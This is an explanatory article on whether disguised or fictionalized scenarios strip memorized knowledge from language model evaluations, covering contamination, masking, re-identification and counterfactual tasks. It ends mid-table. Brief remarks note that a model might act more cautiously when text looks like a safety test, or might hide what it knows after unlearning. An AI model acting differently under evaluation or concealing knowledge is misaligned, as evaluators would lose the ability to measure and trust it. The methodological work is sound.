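# Do Fictionalized Scenarios Remove Real-World Priors from AI Model Evaluations?

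## What a fictionalized test is and what it is meant to remove

A fictionalized scenario, or disguised scenario, is a test for an AI model in which the evaluator has hidden or replaced the real names, facts or rules, or invented new ones. Evaluators use such tests mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models were trained on text about almost every well-known company, war and exam question, so an evaluator who asks about a real case can't easily tell whether the model reasoned its way to the answer or remembered it. Disguising the case is meant to remove the model's real-world priors, meaning anything it learned in training that affects its answer but isn't stated in the scenario.

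An evaluator might describe a crisis between two nuclear powers, Blue and Red. Blue has better technology, a strong navy and a young president who worries about looking weak. Red has a larger army, far fewer warheads and a leader who likes dramatic gestures. Blue's aircraft have just photographed Red's missiles on an island near Blue's coast, and the evaluator asks the model, as Blue's adviser, what to do next. The scenario never mentions the United States, the Soviet Union or Cuba, but most readers who know a little history will recognize the Cuban Missile Crisis by the time they reach the island. It is therefore unclear what changing the names has removed.

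In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models lead two fictional states, Alpha and Beta, through nuclear crises. Payne calls the states "deliberately abstracted", but both are inspired by the early Cold War. Alpha has 1,944 warheads and a president who went to Harvard, while Beta has 347 warheads and 140 army divisions.

The color names come from human wargaming. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Wargames* (2021), following the Naval War College expert Francis McHugh, defines a wargame as a simulation of selected aspects of a conflict under rules fixed in advance. Between the world wars, American planners used Blue for the United States, Red for the British Empire and Orange for Japan. Students at the Naval War College almost certainly knew that Orange meant Japan, because each year ended with a month-long "Big Game" that, according to the Hoover Institution, usually played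 out all or part of the plan for war with Orange.

Invented countries serve the same purpose today. The US Army trains in a world of 24 "notional countries", which Dunn (2025) describes in *The Army's Training Environment* as informed by real ones. The terrain is real so that soldiers can use existing maps, but the borders and names are different. One of the countries, Olvana, is the main challenger in the Indo-Pacific, and the US Army's *Jungle and Arctic Training Highlighted at AUSA Global Force Symposium* likens its capabilities and tactics to those of China's army. Mental Floss' *5 Fictional Countries Where the U.S. Army is Trained to Fight* calls an older enemy, Krasnovia, an "obvious stand-in for the Soviet Union". The invented names keep the material unclassified and avoid making a real state the official enemy, but the resemblance is deliberate, because soldiers are supposed to apply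 what they know of the real army to the invented one. An evaluator who gives a language model a fictionalized scenario often wants the model not to apply what it knows about the real case.

### How a model comes to know things

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program processes enormous quantities of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word (strictly, the next token, which is a word or piece of a word). Nobody enters facts one at a time. If the model gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is", then for the purposes of a test it has learned that fact, from training text that stated it many times in many wordings.

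*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it, and that this correlation emerges early in training. But the models in *LMEnt* (2025) lost some facts that occurred a thousand times or more and learned some that occurred ten times or fewer. So an evaluator who uses the real name of an obscure company or a minor border war cannot assume that the model knows nothing about it.

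Models also memorize long stretches of narrative. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting two whole novels, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly word for word. This is an extreme case. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that memorization varies widely by book and model, although two large models from Meta appeared to hold most of the text of several books. Unlike a novel, a famous crisis is retold in thousands of different wordings, so a model is more likely to hold a memorized narrative of it, meaning the sequence of events and their outcome, than one fixed text.

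A model's expectations come from many sources. After training on enough text about rising powers and failing retailers, it gives some continuations a higher probability than others for any new rising power or failing retailer, including one that an evaluator invented.

Sometimes a model has memorized the test itself, which evaluators call contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) uses the term for training data that contain questions from a benchmark (a standard set of test items) or paraphrases, translations and discussions of them. Web crawlers copy the test files, and bloggers and teachers publish worked solutions. Similar questions also appear in the smaller data sets that developers later use to teach a model to follow instructions. Some developers deliberately include test items to raise their model's rank on a leaderboard.

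*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of overlap between training data and a benchmark: exact copies, paraphrases, and items that merely come from the same distribution, as when a developer trains on one random half of a benchmark and tests on the other. All three can inflate a score. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched one large training corpus and found 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Writing new questions helps for a while, but *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that copies of a new benchmark soon spread across repositories and forums.

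This problem is worse for a test built on history, because even if the evaluator wrote the whole test last week, the outcome of the underlying crisis is already in textbooks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) makes the general point that memory of partial answers or closely related information can undermine a result, just as a leaked test item can.

One way to keep a model from relying on what it already knows is to ask about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend up to a few months past the stated cutoff, and that a model's denial of later knowledge is not reliable evidence. The release date is a much safer limit. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which compares stated cutoffs with measured ones, reports that the developer of Claude 3 Opus gave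 its cutoff as August 2023, while the model's own answer was 2021. To test a model on events before the cutoff, the evaluator has to disguise them.

### Degrees of disguise

Disguises range from blanking out a name to replacing the whole situation. The table shows six degrees of disguise applied to the island crisis.

| Degree | What the evaluator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Puts blank labels in place of names, numbers or dates | Country X finds Country Y's missiles on Island Z. |
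| Pseudonym substitution | Swaps each real name for a plausible invented one, consistently | Averland finds Dravian missiles on San Telmo. |
| Invented entities | Makes up countries and leaders with no single original | Two desert republics quarrel over a satellite launch site. |
| Altered facts | Keeps the case but changes something that happened in it | The American blockade has failed and the missiles in Cuba are ready to fire. |
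| Altered rules | Changes a rule that normally governs such cases | By treaty, whichever side mobilizes first forfeits the island. |
| Wholly new structure | Builds a situation with no familiar counterpart | Nine guilds own shares in one weapon, and a share expires when its owner makes a threat. |

These categories overlap. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) sets two nations against each other over a resource called "oranium", a clear case of invention. The six fictional nations in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) are "not meant to represent any specific country", but real countries inspired their descriptions, so they fall somewhere between invention and pseudonym. Even a color can carry real-world associations, as "Red" does when it names a communist power.

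The methods in the table work in different ways, so their order isn't a neat ranking from weak to strong. Masking and pseudonyms hide which case the model is looking at, but if the model recognizes the case anyway, the answer it remembers is still correct. Changing a fact or rule can make the remembered answer wrong, even if every real name stays.

### What a change of names reaches

An evaluator might hope to remove four things: facts about a named entity, a memorized narrative and its outcome, priors about the type of entity or situation, and expectations about fiction or tests. Renaming directly affects only the first.

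A model that sees the names "United States" and "Khrushchev" in a scenario set in 1962 can use its training to supply facts the scenario leaves out, such as how many warheads the United States had or how Khrushchev had behaved in earlier crises. Removing the names takes away the model's most direct way to recall those facts. Similarly, a model that reads the accounts of "Company X" has no brand name to connect them to what it has read about the real firm.

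A memorized narrative is harder to remove, because names are only one of the cues to it. Missiles on an island, a naval blockade and an exchange of letters between two leaders will suggest the Cuban Missile Crisis whatever names are used, along with its ending, in which the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Renaming removes the narrative only if the model fails at re-identification, which means recognizing the real case behind the fictional one. Experiments are needed to measure how often models fail at this, which presumably depends on how famous the case is and how much detail the evaluator leaves in.

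A type-level prior is an expectation about a kind of thing, such as a rising power or a retailer in decline, and a description can trigger it without a name. The clearest evidence comes from people. Political scientists often ask survey respondents about an unnamed country, for instance one developing nuclear weapons, and tell only some of them that it is a democracy. Any difference in support for an attack should then reflect what people think about attacking democracies. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, showed that the label also made respondents more likely to believe the country was in Europe, where democracies are more common. Asking respondents to consider the scenario in the abstract did not help. Specifying background details helped, but only for those details and others closely correlated with them.

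Some respondents go further and think of a specific real country. In a survey across Brazil, China, Sweden, Japan and Ukraine, *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments* found that around 20% did so, although the researchers had encouraged them not to. This generally did not detectably change the average effects under study, but it could when the country contradicted the description, as when someone told to imagine a democracy thought of a dictatorship. So, at least with people, results can hold even when some participants have a real country in mind.

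These studies surveyed people, so they cannot settle what a language model does with an unnamed democracy. But learning which attributes go together and applying the pattern to a new instance is close to what next-word prediction rewards. People cannot stop doing this when asked, and it would be surprising if models did not do it too.

Fictionalizing a scenario may add priors about fiction and tests when the evaluator meant to remove a prior. A model's training data includes wargames between countries called Red and Blue, classroom exercises about countries called Alpha and Beta, and a great many thrillers. The model might escalate because crises in such stories usually escalate, or it might equally turn cautious because the text looks like a safety test. Either response would be weak evidence of how the model would respond to the same crisis under real names.

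### Ability tests and behavior tests

Whether this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. In an ability test, the evaluator asks a question that has a right answer and marks the model's response. The model might have to add two numbers in base 9, or judge from a firm's accounts whether its profits rose the following year. In a behavior test, the evaluator puts the model in a situation, such as the one on the island, and records what it does, without a right answer to mark it against.

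In most ability tests, a prior is a problem because it can let the model reach the right answer without the ability being tested. A model that remembers that a firm went bankrupt has not shown that it can read the firm's accounts. A famous name may also lead the model to rely on its general impression of the firm instead of the figures on the page, so that the score understates its ability. Some tests are meant to measure knowledge, though, and a medical exam that gave every disease an invented name would no longer test medicine.

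Removing real-world priors is more awkward in tests of behavior, because a real ministry asking a model for advice will use real names. What the model has learned about the United States, China or the Cuban crisis will then affect its advice, so a test that strips all of it out doesn't measure the model as the ministry would use it. Payne similarly argues that some historical grounding is desirable, because using states with no historical resonance would address a different and arguably less policy-relevant question. That seems right, but the grounding also limits what the result can support, since a model that behaves recklessly in a copy of the Cold War may be showing how it handles nuclear crises in general or only how it handles that one.

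Priors can be both a nuisance and the object of study in a single test. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, the model reads nine rounds of fixed escalation between two invented nations, Alpha and Beta, and decides only the tenth. Only the language of the prompt varies. Inventing the nations makes sense because national loyalties would confound the comparison. But Japanese writing about nuclear weapons differs from American writing about them, and a model may well have learned the difference. If its decision changes with the language, that kind of prior is one of the likelier explanations, and renaming the countries would not remove it.

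## What a disguised test can and cannot prove in principle

An evaluator who disguises a real case wants to know how the model would respond if it had never learned about that case. Nobody can observe this directly, because the model has already been trained. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) explains the consequences for economic forecasts, and most of its argument also applies to other disguised scenarios.

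### The answer wanted and the answer observed

Suppose a researcher shows a language model a 2007 newspaper article about the housing market and asks whether the tone is optimistic or negative. The model's training text covers the 2008 crash, and it answers "negative". A model trained only on text from before the crash might answer "optimistic".

Lopez-Lira and colleagues write θ for the weights of the actual model, and θ<sub>t</sub> for the weights the same training procedure would have produced using only information available up to time t. The evaluator wants the answer a model with weights θ<sub>t</sub> would give, but observes the answer from θ. If the two answers are the same, the task is "future-invariant". Copying names or reported figures out of a document is usually future-invariant, but forecasting and judging tone, risk or importance are not. For the island crisis, the evaluator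 can exclude a case instead of everything after a date, so that the answer wanted is the one from a model whose training text left out the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Researchers often add an instruction such as "use only data before 2010" to find out what a model trained only up to 2010 would have predicted. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that the resulting output cannot reveal this. Suppose a model given that instruction predicts that growth will rise. A model trained only up to 2010 might also have predicted a rise, or it might have predicted a fall. Since nobody has trained that earlier model, the researcher sees the same output in either case. The same argument works for any pair of answers, so the output doesn't rule out any answer the earlier model might have given. Statisticians would call the earlier model's prediction non-identified.

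Further prompts don't help, even if the researcher chooses each one in light of the last reply. Extra training meant to make the model forget doesn't help either, because a model that has forgotten and a model that has learned to hide what it knows can give identical answers. A correct forecast may therefore come from skill or from recall. A wrong forecast is also ambiguous, since it may be the model's own mistake or a repeat of what forecasters believed at the time. Telling a model to pretend that its knowledge ends at an earlier date seems to do little in practice. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was almost equally accurate before and after the pretended cutoff.

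The result is this general because it rests on almost no assumptions about how an instruction affects the model. Researchers who add measurements and assumptions can learn more. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, accept that comparing forecasts with outcomes cannot separate reasoning from memory, so they measure recall separately. They give the model only a firm's name and a date and ask whether the share price went up or down, with "unknown" as a third option. For Kodak on July 29, 2020, the day after the company announced a large government loan, Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If forecasts made from headlines predict returns better where this recall is strong, memory is probably influencing the forecasts. They found that pattern before the model's cutoff but not in 2024, after it. Their test can detect recall, but it can't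 show what a model without the memory would have answered.

### Two conditions for valid masking

Masking changes the question instead of asking the model to ignore something. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call it valid if it meets two conditions:

1. The masked task must not depend on later knowledge. The actual model and a model trained only up to time t must give the same answer to it.
2. The model must still show detectable skill, meaning that its accuracy on the masked questions exceeds a baseline.

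The second condition is there because a failure can have more than one explanation. If a model can't predict profits from masked accounts, it may be unable to read accounts, or the masking may have removed the figures it needed.

Choosing the baseline takes some care. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to predict from a one-line description whether a bill had passed the US House of Representatives. It was right 91.2% of the time, but a program that always answered "no" would have been right 92.6% of the time, because only 7.4% of the bills had passed.

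Random guessing can be the wrong baseline even when the outcomes are evenly balanced. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above 2%. They scored the answers by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A model whose training text ended in 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024. It couldn't have remembered those outcomes, so Arunkumar and colleagues attributed such scores to priors about dates and eras. An evaluator using 0.5 as the baseline might have credited that model with skill.

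Masking that meets both conditions can support either of two conclusions. In what Lopez-Lira and colleagues call the task-preserving use, the masked question has the same answer as the original, so the evaluator still gets the answer they wanted. In the capability-demonstrating use, masking changes the question. For example, "What should Kennedy do about the missiles in Cuba?" becomes "What should a well-armed state do about missiles on a nearby island?" Good answers to the new question show that the model can handle questions of that kind, but they don't support any conclusion about what Kennedy should do. Most fictionalized scenarios can serve only this second use, because the names and history they remove would have affected a sensible answer.

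The conditions assume that the question has a right answer, which a behavior test lacks. The first condition still makes sense, because the evaluator can ask whether a model that had never read about Cuba would also have escalated. The second does not carry over directly, because there is no accuracy to compare with a baseline. The evaluator needs another way to check that the disguised scenario contains enough information to reason about, such as testing whether the model's choice changes when Red's forces double.

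### Why failing to find a memory proves little

Any memorization test gives only a lower bound on what the model's weights contain. If the model recites the unemployment rate for a given month, the weights contain that figure, but if it doesn't, a different prompt might still elicit the figure.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues apply the same reasoning to re-identification. GPT-4o could often name the company behind an anonymized earnings call, and they take such a success as proof that the first condition fails. A failure to name the company does not prove that the condition holds, so it is not enough to keep only the texts that the model couldn't identify. For example, a masked call from March 2020 might mention that every store has just closed. A model could recognize the pandemic from that detail and remember how retailers did the next quarter, without knowing which retailer held the call.

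Evaluators sometimes treat a model's failure to identify disguised data as proof that the disguise worked. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), which tests models as stock traders, asked ten models to identify the stock and date behind masked market data. The best model had the right stock among its five guesses 10.2% of the time, not far above chance, and the paper concludes that masking effectively kept the models from using their memory of the identifiers. This is good evidence that the models couldn't name the stock, but it doesn't show whether they still recalled what tends to happen next in that kind of market.

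Reading the model's reasoning isn't a reliable check either. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that when models were told to ignore later events, their reasoning could appear to comply fully while their forecasts still reflected knowledge of those events.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues somewhat overstate what successful re-identification proves, though. Their first condition is about the answer, and a model can recognize a case yet give the same answer it would have given otherwise. They allow for this in their appendix where a pattern is stable over time, such as the market's usual reaction to surprising earnings. Re-identification shows that the model could draw on its memory of the case, but a further comparison is needed to show that doing so changed the answer.

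Cases from after the cutoff avoid the problem, but a test needs enough of them. Suppose a researcher has thousands of questions from before the cutoff and 50 from after it, and the model gets 60% of the later ones right. The standard error of the difference is about √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 7 percentage points. If memory had inflated the earlier score by 7 points, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect it only about a quarter of the time. When the later sample is small, similar accuracy before and after the cutoff is therefore only weak evidence that memory didn't inflate the earlier score. Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend making the later cases the main analysis if there are enough of them to be informative.

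### A condition on the sample

Ludwig and colleagues ask when a model's average error on a researcher's sample matches its average error on the wider population of texts the researcher cares about. They require "no training leakage". Roughly, the texts the researcher chooses must be no more likely than others in the population to have been used in training, unless training on them makes no difference to the model's performance. Otherwise the sample may be full of texts the model has already seen, and the score will be too high. They compare this to omitted variable bias, the error in a statistical analysis when an unmeasured factor affects the result.

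They describe several designs that meet the condition:

- testing a model with fixed, published weights on documents that appeared after its release
- using confidential documents that never entered any public collection
- drawing a random sample from a known collection
- analyzing the complete population, which supports only a description of that population

A test can meet this condition and still fail the first condition for masking. Ludwig and colleagues imagine a researcher who uses a model to predict citation counts from the abstracts of randomly chosen economics papers. Random sampling satisfies their condition even if the model was trained on every paper in the collection, because the sample is no more contaminated than the rest. But the model may have learned in training which papers became famous, so its answer may differ from the one an earlier model would have given. Similarly,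 a bank's confidential memo from 2007 can't have leaked into the training data, but a model given the memo has still been trained on text about the 2008 financial crisis.

A fictionalized crisis is in the same position as the memo. No existing model has trained on a newly written scenario, so the scenario meets the literal wording of the leakage condition even if the model can recall the history it is based on.

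Ludwig and colleagues also doubt how widely masking can work. One bill they study would "revise the boundary of Crater Lake National Park in the State of Oregon", and it isn't obvious what an evaluator should hide. Removing the park and the state leaves little from which to predict anything, but if they stay, the model may recall the bill itself. When given the first half of each bill's description, GPT-4o completed 344 descriptions exactly.

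### How partial recognition can change behavior

Re-identification tests usually ask for a name, so they treat recognition as something that either happens or doesn't. There is some theoretical reason to expect intermediate cases. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, describe a model's output as an average over hidden "concepts", each of which could have produced the text so far:

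p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum (an integral in the original) weights each concept by its probability given the prompt. Xie and colleagues proved their results for a simplified kind of training data and tested them on small networks, so the formula only approximates how a large commercial model behaves. If it is roughly right, a remembered crisis can affect the output even when another concept is more probable.

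The numbers in this example are invented. Let E be a real crisis that ended in escalation, and suppose the model initially gives odds of 1 to 1,000 that a disguised scenario is E. Each cue in the text, such as the island or the blockade, multiplies those odds by 5. The model escalates 90% of the time if the scenario is E and 30% of the time otherwise.

| Cues left in the text | Odds that the case is E | Probability of E | Chance of escalation |
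|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.001 | 30% |
| 2 | 25 to 1,000 | 0.02 | 31% |
| 3 | 125 to 1,000 | 0.11 | 37% |
| 4 | 625 to 1,000 | 0.38 | 53% |
| 5 | 3,125 to 1,000 | 0.76 | 75% |

Four cues leave the model a little short of a probability of 0.4. At exactly 0.4, it escalates with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. Suppose the other 0.6 belongs to a single alternative, that the crisis is invented. If the evaluator now asks which real crisis this is, the model's best answer is "none". The evaluator records a successful disguise, although partial recognition has raised the escalation rate from 30% to 54%. (If the 0.6 were spread thinly over many other crises, E would be the best guess after all.)

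The multiplication assumes that the cues are independent given whether the case is E, which is rarely true of real cues. Even among crises other than E, one with missiles on an island is more likely than most to involve a blockade, so once the missiles are counted, the blockade multiplies the odds by less than 5. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that multiplying dependent evidence over-counts it, and corrects for this by raising each factor to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, chosen here only for illustration, five cues multiply the odds by about 56 instead of 3,125, and the probability of E falls from 0.76 to 0.05.

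Dependence can also make cues reveal more together than their separate factors suggest. Blockades, missiles and letters between leaders each occur in many crises, but a particular combination of them may occur in only one. An evaluator therefore can't certify a disguise by counting the details that remain, and learns more by removing them in different combinations to see whether the model's behavior changes.

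### Three causes of one difference

The obvious way to measure the effect of real-world priors is to run the test twice, once with the real names and once in disguise, and subtract. The difference has three parts:

real score − disguised score = recall removed + useful information lost + effect of the disguise itself

Recall removed is the part of the real-name score that came from remembering the case and that the disguise took away. Useful information lost is whatever the names and details contributed legitimately. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a firm announcing 10,000 layoffs, which is bad news from a retailer close to bankruptcy but may be good news from a profitable technology company cutting costs. After masking, both announcements read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees". The effect of the disguise itself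 covers everything the evaluator added unintentionally, including clumsy placeholders, the associations of a name like "Red" and any hint that the text is a test.

Suppose a model scores 80 on the version with real names and 68 on the disguised version. The 12-point difference might come entirely from recall or entirely from useful information. It might also combine 15 points from recall and 2 from information, minus 5 because the disguised text happened to be easier to read. Testing more cases in the same two versions would measure the total difference more precisely, but it would not show how much each of the three effects contributed.

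The difference between a model's real-name and disguised scores can combine effects that push in opposite directions. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) distinguishes look-ahead bias, where the model knows what happened after a news story, from a distraction effect, where its general knowledge of the company interferes with its reading of the story. Look-ahead bias tends to raise the real-name score, and distraction tends to lower it. The two can cancel, so a difference of zero doesn't show that the names had no influence.

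Researchers disagree about how to interpret the difference. A seminar abstract from the Universidad de Chile describes a method that William Mullins and co-authors call entity neutering, in which a language model removes identifying details and rewrites the text until a second model can't recognize the company. The abstract treats the remaining difference in predictive power as an upper bound on look-ahead bias. That holds only if the other two parts of the difference add up to zero or more and the disguise has removed all recall.

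Wu and colleagues object that the difference can also reflect lost information. They used earnings calls from after the models' stated cutoff, so memory of the outcome should not have helped, and had a model score each call for the risk of a credit downgrade. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score went with a 6.1-point higher chance of a downgrade when the model read the original text, and with increases of 4.7 and 4.9 points under two kinds of anonymization. Recall is unlikely to explain that gap, so an evaluator who saw a similar gap in older data could easily mistake lost information for evidence that anonymization had removed the model's memory.

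Their design shows which extra versions an evaluator needs. The scores below are again invented.

| Version | Cases | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Real names | Before the cutoff | 80 |
| Disguised | Before the cutoff | 68 |
| Disguised, with a key giving the real names | Before the cutoff | 77 |
| Real names | After the cutoff | 70 |
| Disguised | After the cutoff | 63 |

The model has nothing to recall after the cutoff, so the 7-point difference there comes from lost information and the effect of the disguise. Before the cutoff the difference is 12 points, which leaves 5 for recall. The version with a key keeps the altered wording but tells the model that Country X is the United States, so its 3-point loss estimates the effect of the disguise. The other 4 of the 7 points come from lost information.

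This arithmetic is valid only if the last two parts are the same size before and after the cutoff, and if the three parts add together without interacting. The key also can't reproduce every effect of a disguise. A model that knows Country X is the United States may no longer treat the scenario as fiction, in which case any caution or recklessness that fiction provokes would be included in the figure for lost information.

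Testing the same case under several disguises helps show whether the disguise affects the result, as it does if a model escalates under one set of invented names but not another. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reversible methods such as pseudonyms reduced performance less than blanking names out, and that telling the models about the anonymization made no discernible difference. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes exchanging real names between texts, which avoids placeholders but may bring in knowledge about the wrong company.

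An evaluator can also restore useful facts without the name, for example by stating that FIRM_1 is a profitable technology company. If the score recovers, lost information is a likely explanation for the original drop. But each restored fact also hints at the firm's identity, so the score may recover partly because the model recalls what it learned about the firm in training.

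## Familiar tasks with altered rules

Changing a rule of a task, unlike changing a name, can make a remembered answer wrong. A model that has memorized 57 + 26 = 83 can't reuse that answer if the evaluator asks for the sum in base 9, where it is 84. The evaluator doesn't have to hide from the model which rule is different.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a general method in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (They are a different team from the Wu and colleagues who studied earnings calls.) They call a familiar task with one of its usual rules changed a "counterfactual task". They argue that a model with a general ability to add should do about as well in base 9 as in base 10, so a large drop suggests that it has learned a procedure tied to the usual version. They altered 11 tasks, including arithmetic, programming, chess, drawing and finding guitar chords, and tested OpenAI's GPT-4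 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM-2.

### Adding in base 9

Base 9 has no digit 9. The right-hand column counts ones and the next column counts nines, so "57" means five nines and seven ones. To add 57 and 26:

1. Add the right-hand column. 7 + 6 is thirteen, which is one nine and four ones, so write 4 and carry 1.
2. Add the left-hand column. 5 + 2 + 1 is eight, which is less than nine, so write 8.

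The answer in base 9 is 84. In base 10, the sum is 52 + 24 = 76, which is eight nines and four ones. The procedure is ordinary school addition, except that carrying happens at nine instead of ten.

Wu and colleagues gave the models 1,000 two-digit sums in each base. For the unusual bases, they chose only sums whose answers differ from the base-10 answers. For example, 21 + 34 is 55 in both base 9 and base 10, so it wouldn't show which base the model had used. GPT-4 got every base-10 sum right but only 23.4% of the base-9 sums. When told to think step by step, it scored 98.2% in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9.

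A model might fail because it didn't understand the instruction, so each task came with a comprehension check, a much easier question that also depends on the altered rule. For base 9, the check asked which number comes next. For example, 20 comes after 18, because base 9 has no digit 9. GPT-4 got 90% of these questions right, so it usually knew when to carry, but it still got most of the sums wrong.

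The table gives GPT-4's scores, in percent, on five of the tasks when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Task | Altered rule | Usual version | Altered version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Working out what a Python program returns | Positions in a list count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops start in each other's places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
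| Completing a set in the card game SET | Exactly two of the three cards must show the same number | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |
| Logical deduction | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

The altered chess score is barely above the 50% that guessing would give. Scores fell least on logic, but Wu and colleagues suspect that the models could take a shortcut there. If an evaluator replaces "dogs" with "headphones" to make a premise false, a model can put "dogs" back and solve the familiar version. A high score on an altered task therefore doesn't prove that the model worked under the altered rule.

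### The dispute over a scrambled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees how one string changes and applies the same change to another. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say that i j k l becomes i j k m. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 often matched or beat university students on these and several other kinds of analogy. They concluded that it had developed a general ability to reason by analogy.

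Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar puzzles on the web. They scrambled the alphabet and changed letters by two places instead of one. Their alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a. If x y l k becomes x y l b, the last letter has moved two places, past w to b, so t n j r should become t n j a. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six problem types, while 121 undergraduates did about as well as on the original problems. GPT-3 did about as well as the undergraduates only when it had to delete a repeated letter or put given letters in order. Hodel and West note that neither task requires choosing a new letter from the alphabet.

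Their check that GPT-3 understood the scrambled alphabet was weak, because they accepted any accuracy of at least 30% of the original level. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a more careful study with three OpenAI models and 263 people. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, or replaced the letters with symbols. The models were mostly right when asked which letter came before or after another in a given alphabet. On the simplest analogies, people's accuracy stayed roughly level across the alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% of these analogies right and GPT-4 got 45%.

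Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argue that the scrambled task also requires counting, because the solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code, without suggesting what to use it for. GPT-4 mostly used the code to look up positions, and found and applied the rule itself. It solved 70 of 120 problems, and its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the human participants. Without code it did much worse.

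GPT-4's mistakes were also fairly similar to people's. In 46% of its errors, it had followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. One such rule was to swap the second and fourth letters instead of sorting the string. Results were almost the same with a newly scrambled alphabet, so GPT-4 had not simply memorized Hodel and West's published problems.

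The critics showed that GPT-3's and GPT-4's success with the ordinary alphabet didn't transfer to a scrambled one, whereas people's did. The original scores are therefore not evidence of a fully general ability. But the result doesn't show that the models were repeating memorized answers, because GPT-4 could find most of the rules once it had a reliable way to count.

Difficulty with counting doesn't fully explain the results, though, because many of Lewis and Mitchell's simple problems need only the next or previous letter, which the models could usually name when asked. A model also doesn't have to count through the ordinary alphabet because it has memorized the order. Webb and colleagues may therefore be right about what went wrong in the altered task even if memory helped in the original, as the critics argue.

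Webb and colleagues also point to their digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of digits with one cell missing. They invented these for the original study, so the problems could not have been in GPT-3's training data. Lewis and Mitchell later tested GPT-4 on digit matrices and found that replacing the digits with symbols barely changed its accuracy, from 81% to 79%. Moving the blank from the bottom-right corner to a random cell lowered accuracy to 48%, while people did slightly better than before. GPT-4 could identify the position of the blank, and the task did not require counting through a scrambled list. One possible reason for the drop is that filling in the last cell resembles continuing a text, which GPT-4 was trained to do. An evaluator who changed only the symbols would have concluded that GPT-4's skill was robust.

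### Planning problems with disguised names

None of the models in that dispute was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Planning problems better show how much has changed since. In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle, a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. A formal description lists each possible action, the conditions it requires and its effects.

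Mystery Blocksworld keeps all of Blocksworld's conditions and effects but gives the actions and properties unrelated names. Strictly speaking, this is renaming, since the rules don't change. But a reader can guess most of what an action does from a word like "stack", and without it the model has to rely on the formal description. Some early models couldn't solve a single disguised problem, even though the early problems were small. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes a widely used set of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks each.

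In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new, much harder tasks in each of eight planning domains, including Blocksworld (with up to 477 blocks), the box-pushing game Sokoban and package delivery. In the disguised version, random strings replaced every name. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each model solved. Scorpion Maidu is a conventional planning program that is unaffected by names.

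| Solver | Ordinary names | Random strings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
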